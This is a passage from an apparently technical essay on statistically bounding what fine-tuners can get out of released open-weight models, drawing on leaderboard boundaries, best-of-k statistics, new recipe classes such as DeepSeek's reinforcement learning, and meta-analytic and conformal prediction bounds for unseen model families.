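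Some of the mathematics gains might also come from test questions leaking into training data. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes the test as the 1,324 hardest problems in a widely used public collection, so a developer could easily train on them by accident. Zhang and colleagues checked a different test, AIME 2025, for leakage by testing whether models released after the competition scored higher than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. They found a small increase that could easily be chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This is mildly reassuring about AIME, but it doesn't show whether MATH Level 5 questions leaked.

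A developer also can't expect four out of six tests to be stable on other sets of tests. The researchers repeated the analysis on an older version of the leaderboard with six different tests. On that version, the boundaries for school mathematics (GSM8K) and for avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, compute made little or no difference on any of the six except MMLU. A developer that wants to bound performance on a new test can't know in advance whether the test will behave like MMLU-Pro or like MATH Level 5.

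### Models from new families

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated models that were not on the leaderboard. These models came out between April 2024 and March 2026, so some appeared a year after the last data used to fit the boundary. The researchers plotted models built on old base models separately from those built on new ones such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

The old boundary stayed above the best new scores on five of the six tests. The exception was again mathematics, where several models from new families scored clearly above it. The mathematics boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of a general rise among smaller models. These results appear only as plots, without a coverage rate for the new families, so they don't give developers a number for widening a bound.

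Still, a year is a much better test than three months, and five out of six is a good result. But most of this evidence comes from new fine-tunes of familiar base models. The researchers chose 1,346 of the added models by popularity on Hugging Face and list their base models. Three of the base models listed by name are from new families (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-1B). These three have at most 4 billion parameters each and account for 171 of the 1,346 models, or 13%. The researchers also picked some recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand.

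A new fine-tune of an old base model matches what happens after a release, when the weights stay the same while outsiders try new recipes. The study is therefore better evidence about what will happen to a familiar model over the next year than about where an unfamiliar one will start.

### What a developer would have to add

Zhang and colleagues designed the boundary for people who want to know what score a given training budget can reliably achieve. They use the 98th percentile rather than the maximum partly because their data contain outliers. They also argue that a curve through the maximum would partly reflect how many people had fine-tuned each base model, and that a percentile has a coverage rate that can be checked against later data. In practice, they write, one rarely cares about the single best model anyone has ever trained.

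In a set of 5,000 models, about 100 lie above a 98% boundary by design, and the boundary doesn't show how far above it they are. A developer deciding on an open-weight release does care about such a model if its ability is real. In one extreme example from the study, a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next-best fine-tunes of the same base model reached only 0.36 and 0.08. The model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its creator was aiming at the tests. The researchers argue that many people usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from leaked questions, but they did not investigate this one. A release forecast shouldn't discard such a result until somebody has investigated it.

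The choice of tests is a more serious limitation. None of the six tests measures how well a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and public leaderboards generally don't include tests that do. Somebody would have to run such tests on a large collection of fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues reduce this work by selecting the models that most reduce the uncertainty in the curve relative to their size, and spreading the selection across the range of compute. With about 20% of the work of a full evaluation, their method produced nearly the same boundaries as the complete data. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

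Even if testing were cheaper, the people who submit fine-tunes to a leaderboard would still usually be trying to improve at chat, mathematics or following instructions. The 98th percentile of their scores on a biology test would come from models that mostly weren't trained for it, and many of those models would still refuse some of the questions, as the released gpt-oss did. A boundary fitted to those scores could be far below what someone could reach by training for the dangerous skill. A developer would need fine-tunes aimed at that skill, and few of those are public.

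The boundary is also least certain for large models. Of the about 2,700 leaderboard models whose base models Zhang and colleagues list, only 144 have a base model with 27 billion parameters or more. Their time test used only later models whose compute fell within the range of the earlier ones, to avoid extending the curve. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of time, but the test gives no evidence about models larger than those in the data.

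Extending a sigmoid is risky because the estimate of its ceiling depends on the part of the curve with the fewest points. The invented curve from earlier has a ceiling of 0.85. A second curve with a ceiling of 1.00 (y₀ = 0.05, L = 0.95, β = 1.35, a = −32.74) differs from it by less than one percentage point everywhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so we couldn't realistically collect enough data in that range to distinguish them. At 10²⁶ operations, the first curve gives 81% and the second 92%.

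### When compute stops being a good guide

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the record of Anthropic's pretraining losses. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

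Better algorithms affect a release bound in two ways that are easy to confuse. If the developer has improved its pretraining, its new base model will be better than older models trained with the same compute, so a boundary fitted to those models will be too low on the day of release. If fine-tuning improves after the release, the boundary will become too low later.

Estimates of the overall speed vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times for models catching up with an earlier level, including improvements in fine-tuning. Suppose a developer's new model is a year ahead of the models behind the first invented curve, and its efficiency gains apply fully to the test. At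 10²⁴ operations, a sixfold gain would raise the boundary from 45% to 66%, a 16-fold gain to 74%, and a 60-fold gain to 80%. Looking up the boundary by compute alone would therefore give a figure 21 to 35 points too low.

The leaderboard is a poor place to look for such rapid progress, so the stable boundaries on four of the six tests are weak evidence against it. The same few base models appear in period after period, so improvements in pretraining hardly show up, and hobbyists don't fine-tune with the resources of a leading laboratory. When Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to leading models from several companies, including hosted models, compute still predicted scores on GPQA, but more compute brought no visible gain on MATH Level 5 or a mock mathematics competition.

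Capability can also change considerably after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. They scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. Kaplan attributes these gains to reinforcement learning. Neither compute nor loss, which describes a base model's quality more directly, would have predicted them.

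A developer could use loss instead of compute, or use both, and the boundary would then at least reflect improvements in pretraining. But companies measure loss on different texts, so their values aren't directly comparable. This approach would be easiest for a developer with many earlier models of its own.

### What refitting can do

Zhang and colleagues write that the true boundary could lie above their estimate if a model family or type of recipe missing from their data does better at the same compute. If a new, better type of recipe appeared, more models than expected would exceed the estimated boundary in the next period, and the curve should then be refitted.

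Refitting is a good answer for a company that is planning its next training run or that hosts its models. It is also useful to a developer with an unreleased model, who can use the corrected boundary when deciding whether to release it. For weights that are already public, a refit can only change what people believe about them. The news could still prompt governments, software maintainers or DNA synthesis companies to strengthen their defences, which would help if they hear it early enough.

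A developer may not notice early that too many models exceed the boundary. Suppose 2% of models should exceed it, but the true rate has doubled to 4%. If the developer refits the boundary when at least five of 100 new fine-tunes exceed it, the chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 2% is about 5%, and the chance of detecting the doubling is only 37%. With 500 new fine-tunes and a threshold of 16, the false-alarm rate is about the same and the chance of detection rises to about 85%. These calculations treat the fine-tunes as independent, which makes the check look more reliable than it is, because people copy successful recipes.

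The estimate also depends on someone continuing to collect scores. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, and the later results exist only because Zhang and colleagues ran the tests themselves. Even a well-maintained collection would cover only published models, and someone who fine-tunes a model to cause harm has good reason to keep it private.

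## How can a bound cover fine-tuning recipes that nobody has tried yet?

A boundary fitted to published fine-tunes describes methods that people already use. After a release, outsiders may make thousands more attempts with those methods, and somebody may invent a method unlike any of them. Statistics can account for the extra attempts fairly well, provided the developer counts its own evidence honestly. New methods are much harder to account for, because nobody can predict their performance from data on the old ones.

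### How the best score grows with the number of attempts

Suppose attempts are independent, and let F(y) be the probability that a single attempt scores at most y. The best of k attempts is at most y only if all k of them are, so

$$P(\text{best of } k \le y) = F(y)^k.$$

In the running illustration, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected best score is then about 47.7 for 10 attempts, 52.5 for 100 and 56.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, but under a bell curve the expected best score never stops rising. After about 22,000 attempts, there is an even chance that at least one has reached the invented danger threshold of 60.

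A common shortcut for the expected best score is μ + σ√(2 ln k), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It gives 50.7, 55.2 and 58.6 for the same three cases, which is two or three points too high. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why the best of many noisy scores looks better than it is. The paper studied the gains from choosing the best of 21 language models for each test question, and found that luck inflated the estimated accuracy by up to 8.7% when there were at most ten answers per question to judge from.

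Luck affects fine-tuning scores in the same way. Suppose the standard deviation of 5 combines real differences between recipes (4 points) with measurement noise (3 points). The best of 100 observed scores would average 52.5, but the recipe that earned it would average only about 48 on a retest. The truly best recipe, which may be a different one, would average about 50. A developer should retest the winning recipe on fresh questions before reporting what the model can do. Without a retest, the winning score tends to be too high, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

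A developer can also estimate the chance that future attempts won't beat its best result, without assuming that results follow a bell curve. If n past attempts and k future ones are all of the same kind, each of the n + k is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the developer has already seen the best is n/(n + k). After ten attempts, with 100 still to come, that chance is 9%. To raise it to 95%, the developer would have to make 1,900 attempts.

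### Sixty runs that are worth about seven

Suppose a developer tries 6 recipes and runs each 10 times. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same recipe, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between recipes. For estimating the average score, G recipes with m runs each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Gm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With ρ = 0.8, the 60 runs are worth 60/8.2, or about 7. Further repeats would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of runs of these six recipes would be worth only 7.5.

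Dependence between the runs also affects the best score, though less than it affects the average. In the illustration, the best of these 60 runs would score about 49 on average, compared with about 52 if the runs were independent.

A developer that ignored this could overstate its confidence under Wilks's rule, which requires 59 independent draws for 95% confidence. Its 60 runs would appear to be enough, but they are equivalent to only seven draws, which give about 30% confidence. Running 60 genuinely different recipes once each would provide much better evidence.

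If outsiders' attempts depend on one another, the best of them is less likely to exceed the developer's bound. A thousand people who copy three popular recipes make far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, so their best score will probably be lower than the formula gives for 1,000. But a developer can't know on release day how much copying there will be.

### Curves of best score against effort

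Researchers who compare models have a similar problem, because a model can look better just because somebody tuned it for longer. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score as a curve across budgets, now called a tuning curve, from one attempt up to as many as the researchers made. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues found that the original estimate is biased and tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction for a release. They also found that bootstrapped intervals around it were poor. One reason is that resampling old scores can never produce a score above the best one already observed.

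*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) replaces the bootstrap with bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The method first sets limits on F from the ranked scores, then raises those limits to the power k. It requires independent draws from a fixed list of settings, such as a range of learning rates and batch sizes. In simulations based on 1,024 fine-tuning runs of each of two small language models, the bands contained the whole curve exactly as often as stated.

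A developer needs about 6.25 × k runs to bound the first k attempts with 80% confidence. Forty-eight runs therefore cover about eight attempts, and covering 100 attempts would take about 625 runs. If there are more attempts than the runs can cover, the upper band rises to the highest possible score.

Fewer runs are enough if the developer assumes something about the top of the distribution. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, argue that average scores near the best settings look like the top of a smooth hill. If β is the height of the hill, the probability of drawing settings that score above y is

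$$1 - F(y) = \left(\frac{\beta - y}{\beta - \alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},$$

where α is the bottom of the fitted range and γ is roughly the number of settings that really matter. (The full version adds normally distributed luck.) Under this formula, unlike a bell curve, the best average score approaches a ceiling, and γ determines how quickly.

Suppose the range from α to β is 40 points. If two settings matter, the median best of ten attempts is 2.7 points below the ceiling, and the best of 100 is 0.3 points below. If four settings matter, the gaps are 10.4 and 3.3 points.

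The researchers tested the theory with 1,024 runs in each of three cases, including fine-tuning a language model, and the curves fitted closely. With only 48 runs, the distribution-free bands again became useless after eight attempts, but the fitted bands extended past all 48. The researchers chose by eye where the hill begins, so two analysts could get somewhat different bands.

The ceiling also applies only to one list of settings. In the fine-tuning case, the researchers varied five settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but kept the training data and method fixed. An estimate of β therefore can't cover an outsider who collects better data. In the example from Luo and colleagues, changing the settings and cleaning the data together raised a score by 28 points.

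Good settings may at least be easier to find for large models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch with randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. At those rates, a developer would need 37 attempts with the smaller models, or 10 with the larger ones, for a 95% chance of at least one such result. If the trend continues and also holds for fine-tuning, a developer could find near-best settings for a known recipe on a large model in few runs. Both conditions are uncertain, since these models are tiny by current standards and the experiments concern pretraining.

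### When a new class of recipe arrives

A recipe class is a group of recipes that share a method. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much difference a new class can make. Its researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first giving it worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training favoured answers that scored above the average for that question. Over thousands of training steps, the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work.

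*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 77.9%, or 86.7% when the model's most common answer over repeated attempts is scored.

For a release forecast, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more relevant than the comparison with the starting score. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the same base model the ordinary way, using worked examples and then more conventional reinforcement learning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-V3, was released in December 2024 and scored 39.2%. If a forecaster had sampled ordinary recipes and found that average, with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the new result would have been nearly eight standard deviations above the average, and no realistic number of further attempts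 with ordinary recipes would have come close to it.

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both started from the same base model.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning (V3) | New class (R1-Zero) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 43.2 | 88.1 | +44.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | +38.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | +16.7 |
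| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | +13.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | +1.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 | −37.4 |

A single allowance for "a new class of recipe" would therefore be far too large for some tests and far too small for others. DeepSeek's researchers say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run, so the gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence of what the method could do there. DeepSeek-R1, which combined the new method with worked examples, recovered the loss on Aider-Polyglot, scoring 53.3.

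An alert forecaster might have expected something like this by December 2024, because OpenAI had launched its reasoning model o1 that September. Developers who released weights earlier had less warning. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, and its official fine-tune scored 7.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek later applied the new method to the same family's base model and reached 22.3%. Small-scale trials could also have led a forecaster to underestimate the gains. DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the large gains appeared only with larger models.

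An old class of recipes can also produce much better results when somebody releases a stronger model to learn from. Distillation, for example, is a form of supervised fine-tuning whose results depend on which models are available. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached only 47.0%. Nobody could have run that distillation before R1 existed, so a five-year bound on a model released today is partly a forecast of the strongest model that outsiders will be able to learn from in five years.

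### Why old recipes cannot bound a new class

Two futures could differ only in how well the next new class of recipes does on the named test, reaching 45 in one and 90 in the other. Each existing recipe scores the same in both, so a developer would have the same data however many times it reran them, and any method that uses only those data would give the same bound. A bound below 90 would fail in the second future, and a bound of 90 or more would be nearly useless in the first.

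The developer has to add an assumption that connects new classes of recipes to old ones. It could assume, for instance, that classes arrive in random order of strength. After six classes, the chance that the seventh is the strongest so far would be one in seven, or 14%. That chance falls to 5% only after 19 classes, and fine-tuning doesn't have 19 clearly different ones. The assumption is probably too optimistic anyway, because people adopt a new method when it beats the old ones and forget most of those that don't.

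A developer can check such assumptions by leaving out one class at a time, calculating a bound from the remaining results, and recording whether the omitted class exceeds it and by how much. None of the prediction studies discussed earlier did this deliberately, but *DeepSeek-R1* contains enough numbers for two small examples. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, leaving out reinforcement learning on checkable answers and using the best ordinary result as the forecast would have produced a miss of 38.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 points on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-32B, leaving out distillation from R1 and using the reinforcement-learning result would have produced a miss of 25.6 points on AIME 2024.

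Testing more models doesn't solve the shortage of classes. If reinforcement learning exceeds the bound on ten different models, that is still evidence about only one class. The results also depend on how the developer defines a class. If it counts every change in learning rate as a new class, it will pass the test easily, because each set of results it leaves out closely resembles some of the rest. If it uses broad classes, it may have only four or five, and its results will be less misleading but very uncertain.

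### Naming what the bound covers

A developer can state a conditional bound, which holds for named classes of fine-tuning recipe, a stated budget and a period with an end date. A test result on its own cannot establish an upper bound. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model.

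*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a reasonable minimum for the list of classes. It recommends that testers try "reasonably foreseeable capability enhancements", including fine-tuning and added tools, especially for models intended for open release. By this standard, a developer releasing weights in December 2024 should probably have included training for long reasoning, since o1 was already public. Developers can't test every variation, however. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attempt can differ in its learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that testing every combination would take prohibitive computation.

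A conditional bound remains correct if somebody crosses the threshold with a method outside the list, but the harm is the same. The developer should therefore also estimate how likely this is. Suppose the bound holds for the named classes with 95% probability, and experts see a 20% chance that a new class will exceed it within the period. If the two risks are independent, the probability that the bound holds for all methods is only 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The 20% is a judgement, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that no new class will exceed the bound.

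### Bounds for different budgets

A developer can state separate bounds for adversaries with different budgets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that the resources used in testing "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The review gives the company 75% on this point and recommends more detail on those resources, such as the amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

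Suppose one attempt costs $10,000. The table gives both the expected best score, assuming the mean of 40 and standard deviation of 5 are exact, and the joint bound calculated earlier from only ten scores.

| Budget | Attempts | Expected best score | 95% joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| $1 million | 100 | 52.5 | 65.1 |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 56.2 | about 75 |

With a danger threshold of 60, the developer could defend releasing the model if fine-tuners had only the smallest budget, but not if they had either of the other two. The smallest budget is irrelevant if the developer expects someone with a larger budget to publish the result.

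A larger budget also makes more classes of recipe affordable. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost $202,000, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and that the whole process that led to R1 cost $294,000. These figures exclude pretraining and the earlier experiments. Somebody with $100,000 could not have paid for the R1-Zero run in January 2025, but the adversary OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who had a seven-figure budget, could have paid for several. The same class will become affordable on smaller budgets as chips and methods improve, so each row of such a table needs a date.

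### Adding a factor for later improvements

A developer could add an allowance based on how much past methods gained, rather than try to predict the next method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing among several answers, and compared them by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched the gain from increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

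A curve relating compute to scores can convert such a factor into a gain in percentage points. On the invented curve from the previous section, a model that scores 39.2% would rise to about 59% with a fivefold factor and 72% with a twentyfold one. DeepSeek's new method took V3-Base to 77.9% on AIME 2024. If the curve had described that test, even the twentyfold factor, for the strongest techniques in the 2023 survey, would have been too small. On MMLU, either factor would probably have been far too large.

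The survey is also old, and it measured techniques mostly one at a time, while an outsider can combine them. Fowler and colleagues' 2026 results suggest how much a combination could add without any training. Choosing the best of their 21 models for each question reduced errors by 54% on average, compared with the best single model at the same cost. Choosing among repeated answers as well reduced them by 82%. These are ideal figures, since they assume that somebody always knows which model or answer to choose. That assumption is plausible for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as many programming problems. A developer that uses a factor should therefore base it on recent gains for the same kind of task, including gains from combinations.

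### Is it too cautious to test harder than any adversary would?

The remaining option is to put more effort into fine-tuning before release than any likely adversary would afterwards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort". It points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is no natural place to stop, and it leaves open how much effort is right.

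The objection is convincing for a hosted model, because the company can test again when a new technique appears and might do more good by spending the time on safeguards.

Neither argument carries over well to an irreversible release whose safeguards outsiders can remove. The relevant adversary is also the strongest one over the whole period the bound covers, and that adversary will have newer tools, cheaper chips and better models to learn from. A developer that spends twice as much as today's strongest adversary may still get less capability out of the model than an average adversary could three years later.

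Shah and colleagues are still right that effort can be wasted. In the illustration, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts of a familiar kind adds only 3.7 points to the expected best score, while one new class of method added 38.7 points on AIME 2024. A developer with money for a thousand attempts would do better to make a hundred with known recipes and spend the rest trying less-explored methods on the full-sized model. It could also distil from its strongest model, released or not, to approximate what outsiders will be able to do once models of that strength are public. A small company without such a model can't run this test, so it needs a larger allowance for distillation than a leading laboratory.

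## How much wider must the bound be for a model unlike those used to fit the forecast?

Most records of fine-tuned scores contain many models from a few families. They are a good guide to the next model from one of those families, but a weaker one to a model from a new family or one much larger than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues found that several models from new families scored above their old mathematics boundary, but they gave no rate that a developer could turn into a margin. The extra width depends mainly on the number of families in the record, and very little on the number of models.

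### Fifty models from six families

Models in a family tend to share strengths and weaknesses because they have data and training in common. If unusually good data makes one model better at mathematics than expected from its compute, the others will probably be better too. Once a few models in the family have been tested, a tenth therefore adds little information about the family and almost none about how another developer's models will behave.

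The formula used earlier for repeated runs of one recipe also applies to siblings, the models within a family. Suppose that, after adjusting for size, family averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, and models within a family have a standard deviation of 3 points around their family's average. The correlation between siblings is then 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. Fifty models spread about evenly over six families would then give about as much information about the overall average as seven independent models. Adding more models from the same six families could not raise that number above 7.5.

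Even separate model families are not fully independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and distil from one another's models. Six families may therefore provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

### A bound for a family nobody has seen

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials of one treatment, because the trials differ in their patients and methods. They often report a confidence interval for the average effect, which doesn't show how much the effect could differ in a new setting. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple prediction interval for the effect in a new trial. With families in place of trials, its upper end is

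$$\hat\mu + t_{k-2}(0.95)\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where μ̂ is the average over k families, τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation between families, SE(μ̂) is the standard error of the average, and t is the 95% quantile of Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose six families have best fine-tuned scores that average 50, with a between-family standard deviation of 6. The standard error is 6/√6, or 2.45, and t is 2.132. The bound for a new family is

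$$50 + 2.132 \times \sqrt{36 + 6} \approx 63.8.$$

A bound on the average alone would leave out the 36 and give 55.2. The invented danger threshold of 60 lies between the two bounds, so a developer that used the bound on the average would release weights it would have withheld under the correct bound.

The bound of 63.8 applies to the new family's typical level. A single model can also differ from its family's level, and adding the within-family variance of 9 under the square root raises the bound to 65.2. The observed family averages vary partly because each comes from a limited number of models, and Higgins and colleagues warn against using the raw spread of these averages as τ, the spread of the true family levels.

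More families would lower the bound, but each added family would lower it by less. The table varies the number of families while holding the average and standard deviation fixed.

| Families | 95% upper bound for a new family |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 69.6 |
| 6 | 63.8 |
| 10 | 61.7 |
| 20 | 60.7 |
| Unlimited | 59.9 |

When the forecast is fitted to only three model families, the bound is so wide that it is nearly useless. With more than ten, most of the remaining width comes from real differences between families, which more data cannot remove.

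The bound is also less reliable than the formula suggests. With six families and a measured standard deviation of 6, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3.7 to 14.7. The t distribution is meant to account for this uncertainty, but *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls its use here an ad hoc modification. In an example from Higgins and colleagues with 14 studies, the formula gave an interval from −0.01 to 0.74. A Bayesian analysis that accounted more fully for the uncertainty about τ gave −0.12 to 0.84, about 28% wider.

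*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of sets of studies to measure how much this matters. With seven studies that differed strongly, the formula's 95% intervals covered about 80–90% of new true effects on average. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates many plausible values of the average and the spread, reached about 94%. The bootstrap takes far more computing than the formula, but very little compared with a single fine-tuning run, so a developer with few families should prefer it.

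Even when average coverage is acceptable, individual intervals can cover far too little. In a similar simulation with five studies, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of true effects, while a few covered only 20–60%. A developer that publishes one bound can't tell whether its bound is one of those with low coverage. The most dangerous bounds arise when the families in the record happen to resemble one another, because the estimated spread is then too small.

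Mátrai and colleagues found that skewed or two-peaked distributions hardly changed average coverage, but they checked two-sided intervals, and none of their distributions had heavy tails. If an occasional family is far better than the rest, an upper bound could fail more often than their results imply.

The formula also assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case could have appeared anywhere in the sequence of past cases. Higgins and colleagues treat this as a judgement that, before seeing the results, an analyst has no reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. A developer releasing its strongest model does have such a reason. It should first adjust for known differences such as compute, then ask whether the new model's deviation from the forecast is likely to resemble past deviations. If the developer knows of an advantage it has not adjusted for, such as a new pretraining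 method, the assumption fails.

### Small siblings as a guide to larger ones

If a developer has already measured smaller models from the same family, it can use them to estimate the family's level. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, do this for twelve tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 285 models. They describe each family by four hidden numbers, which roughly correspond to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. For a model i in family l, the four abilities are

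$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i.$$

Here α_l is the family's starting level in each skill, and x_i contains the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of the amount of training text, and their product. The coefficients β measure how much each skill improves with size and text. An S-shaped curve then converts the skills into a score on each test, with some random variation around the curve.

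If a family's 7-billion-parameter model does better at mathematics than expected from its size and training text, the estimate of that family's α for mathematics rises, and so does the forecast for its 70-billion-parameter model. The method also accounts for skills growing at different rates. For example, mathematics depended more on the amount of training text, and common sense more on model size.

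Knowing the family matters a great deal. In a comparison of simpler methods, a curve based on compute alone missed the scores of held-out models by 14.2 points on average. Giving each family its own starting level reduced the error to 4.8 points. The four-skill method had an error of 7.1 points, so its advantage is that it provides interpretable skills and intervals. (The description of this comparison leaves it unclear which relatives of the held-out models stayed in the data.)

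To check the intervals, Cai and colleagues held out ten larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B, while keeping smaller versions in the data. They found that nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores, but didn't report the percentage. The ten models come from only six families, so this test also has closer to six independent cases than ten. It supports using the method for a larger member of a known family, but doesn't test it on a new family.

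The intervals were narrow for most tests but wide for GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories), where scores do not rise cleanly with model size. Most of the intervals' width came from random variation that remains even when the family's abilities are known, so data from more families would not narrow them much. Zhang and colleagues' upper boundary was very stable on GPQA and MuSR. The results are compatible because individual scores can vary widely below a stable boundary.

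Some of the estimates behind the intervals may be less certain than stated. Cai and colleagues simulated data with known parameters and checked how often their 95% confidence intervals contained the true values. The intervals for the effects of size and text mostly did well, with coverage of 91–100%. But for one test's difficulty, coverage fell from 90% with 100 families to 53% with 200. Coverage should have improved with more data, so the fitting procedure probably introduces a bias. The effect on score predictions may be small, because random variation accounts for most of the width of the prediction intervals.

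Cai and colleagues count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. This gives them 170 families, but dozens of these are fine-tunes of Llama 3, which are far from independent. It also means that scores from a base model don't establish the level of its future fine-tunes. To use this method for a release, a developer would need scores from small siblings that it had fine-tuned with the recipe in question.

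### When no member of the family has been measured

Without any scores from the family, the method cannot estimate α_l, so it uses the distribution of α across all past families. It then forecasts for an average family with the same size and training text, and the interval has to cover the whole spread between families.

A simpler calculation shows how much one measured sibling is worth. Take the earlier standard deviations of 6 between families and 3 within them, and assume that these and the average of 50 are known exactly. If n siblings have been measured and adjusted for size, the remaining variance in the family's level is

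$$\frac{1}{1/36 + n/9}.$$

The standard deviation of the family's level is 6 points with no siblings, 2.7 with one and 2.0 with two. For a single new model, which also varies around its family's level, the margin in a 95% upper bound is 11.0 points with no siblings, 6.6 with one and 5.9 with two, so most of the reduction comes from the first sibling.

A smaller margin doesn't always mean a lower bound. Suppose the measured sibling scores 56 after the adjustment for size. The best forecast for the family moves four-fifths of the way from 50 to 56, to 54.8, and the bound becomes 61.4, compared with 61.0 without a measured sibling. The forecast rises because the sibling's score shows that this family is stronger than average.

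A developer with a new architecture can therefore fine-tune its own small models before it releases the large one. This takes little compute compared with pretraining the large model, and it provides evidence about a family whose behavior the developer would otherwise have to guess. But the calculation, like Cai and colleagues' method, assumes that every family gains equally from extra size. Cai and colleagues list different gains for different families as future work. For example, DeepSeek's trials on smaller models did not show the large gains it got from reinforcement learning on a larger one, so a forecast based on the smaller models would have been badly misleading.

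### Conformal prediction, step by step

The random-effects bound assumes a bell curve. Conformal prediction uses ranks instead and assumes only exchangeability. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the standard version, which splits the data in two. With one score per family, it produces an upper bound on a new family's score as follows.

1. Divide the past families at random into a fitting group and a calibration group.
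2. Fit the forecasting method to the first group only.
3. Forecast each family in the calibration group, and record the actual score minus the forecast. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
5. Add that error to the forecast for the new family.

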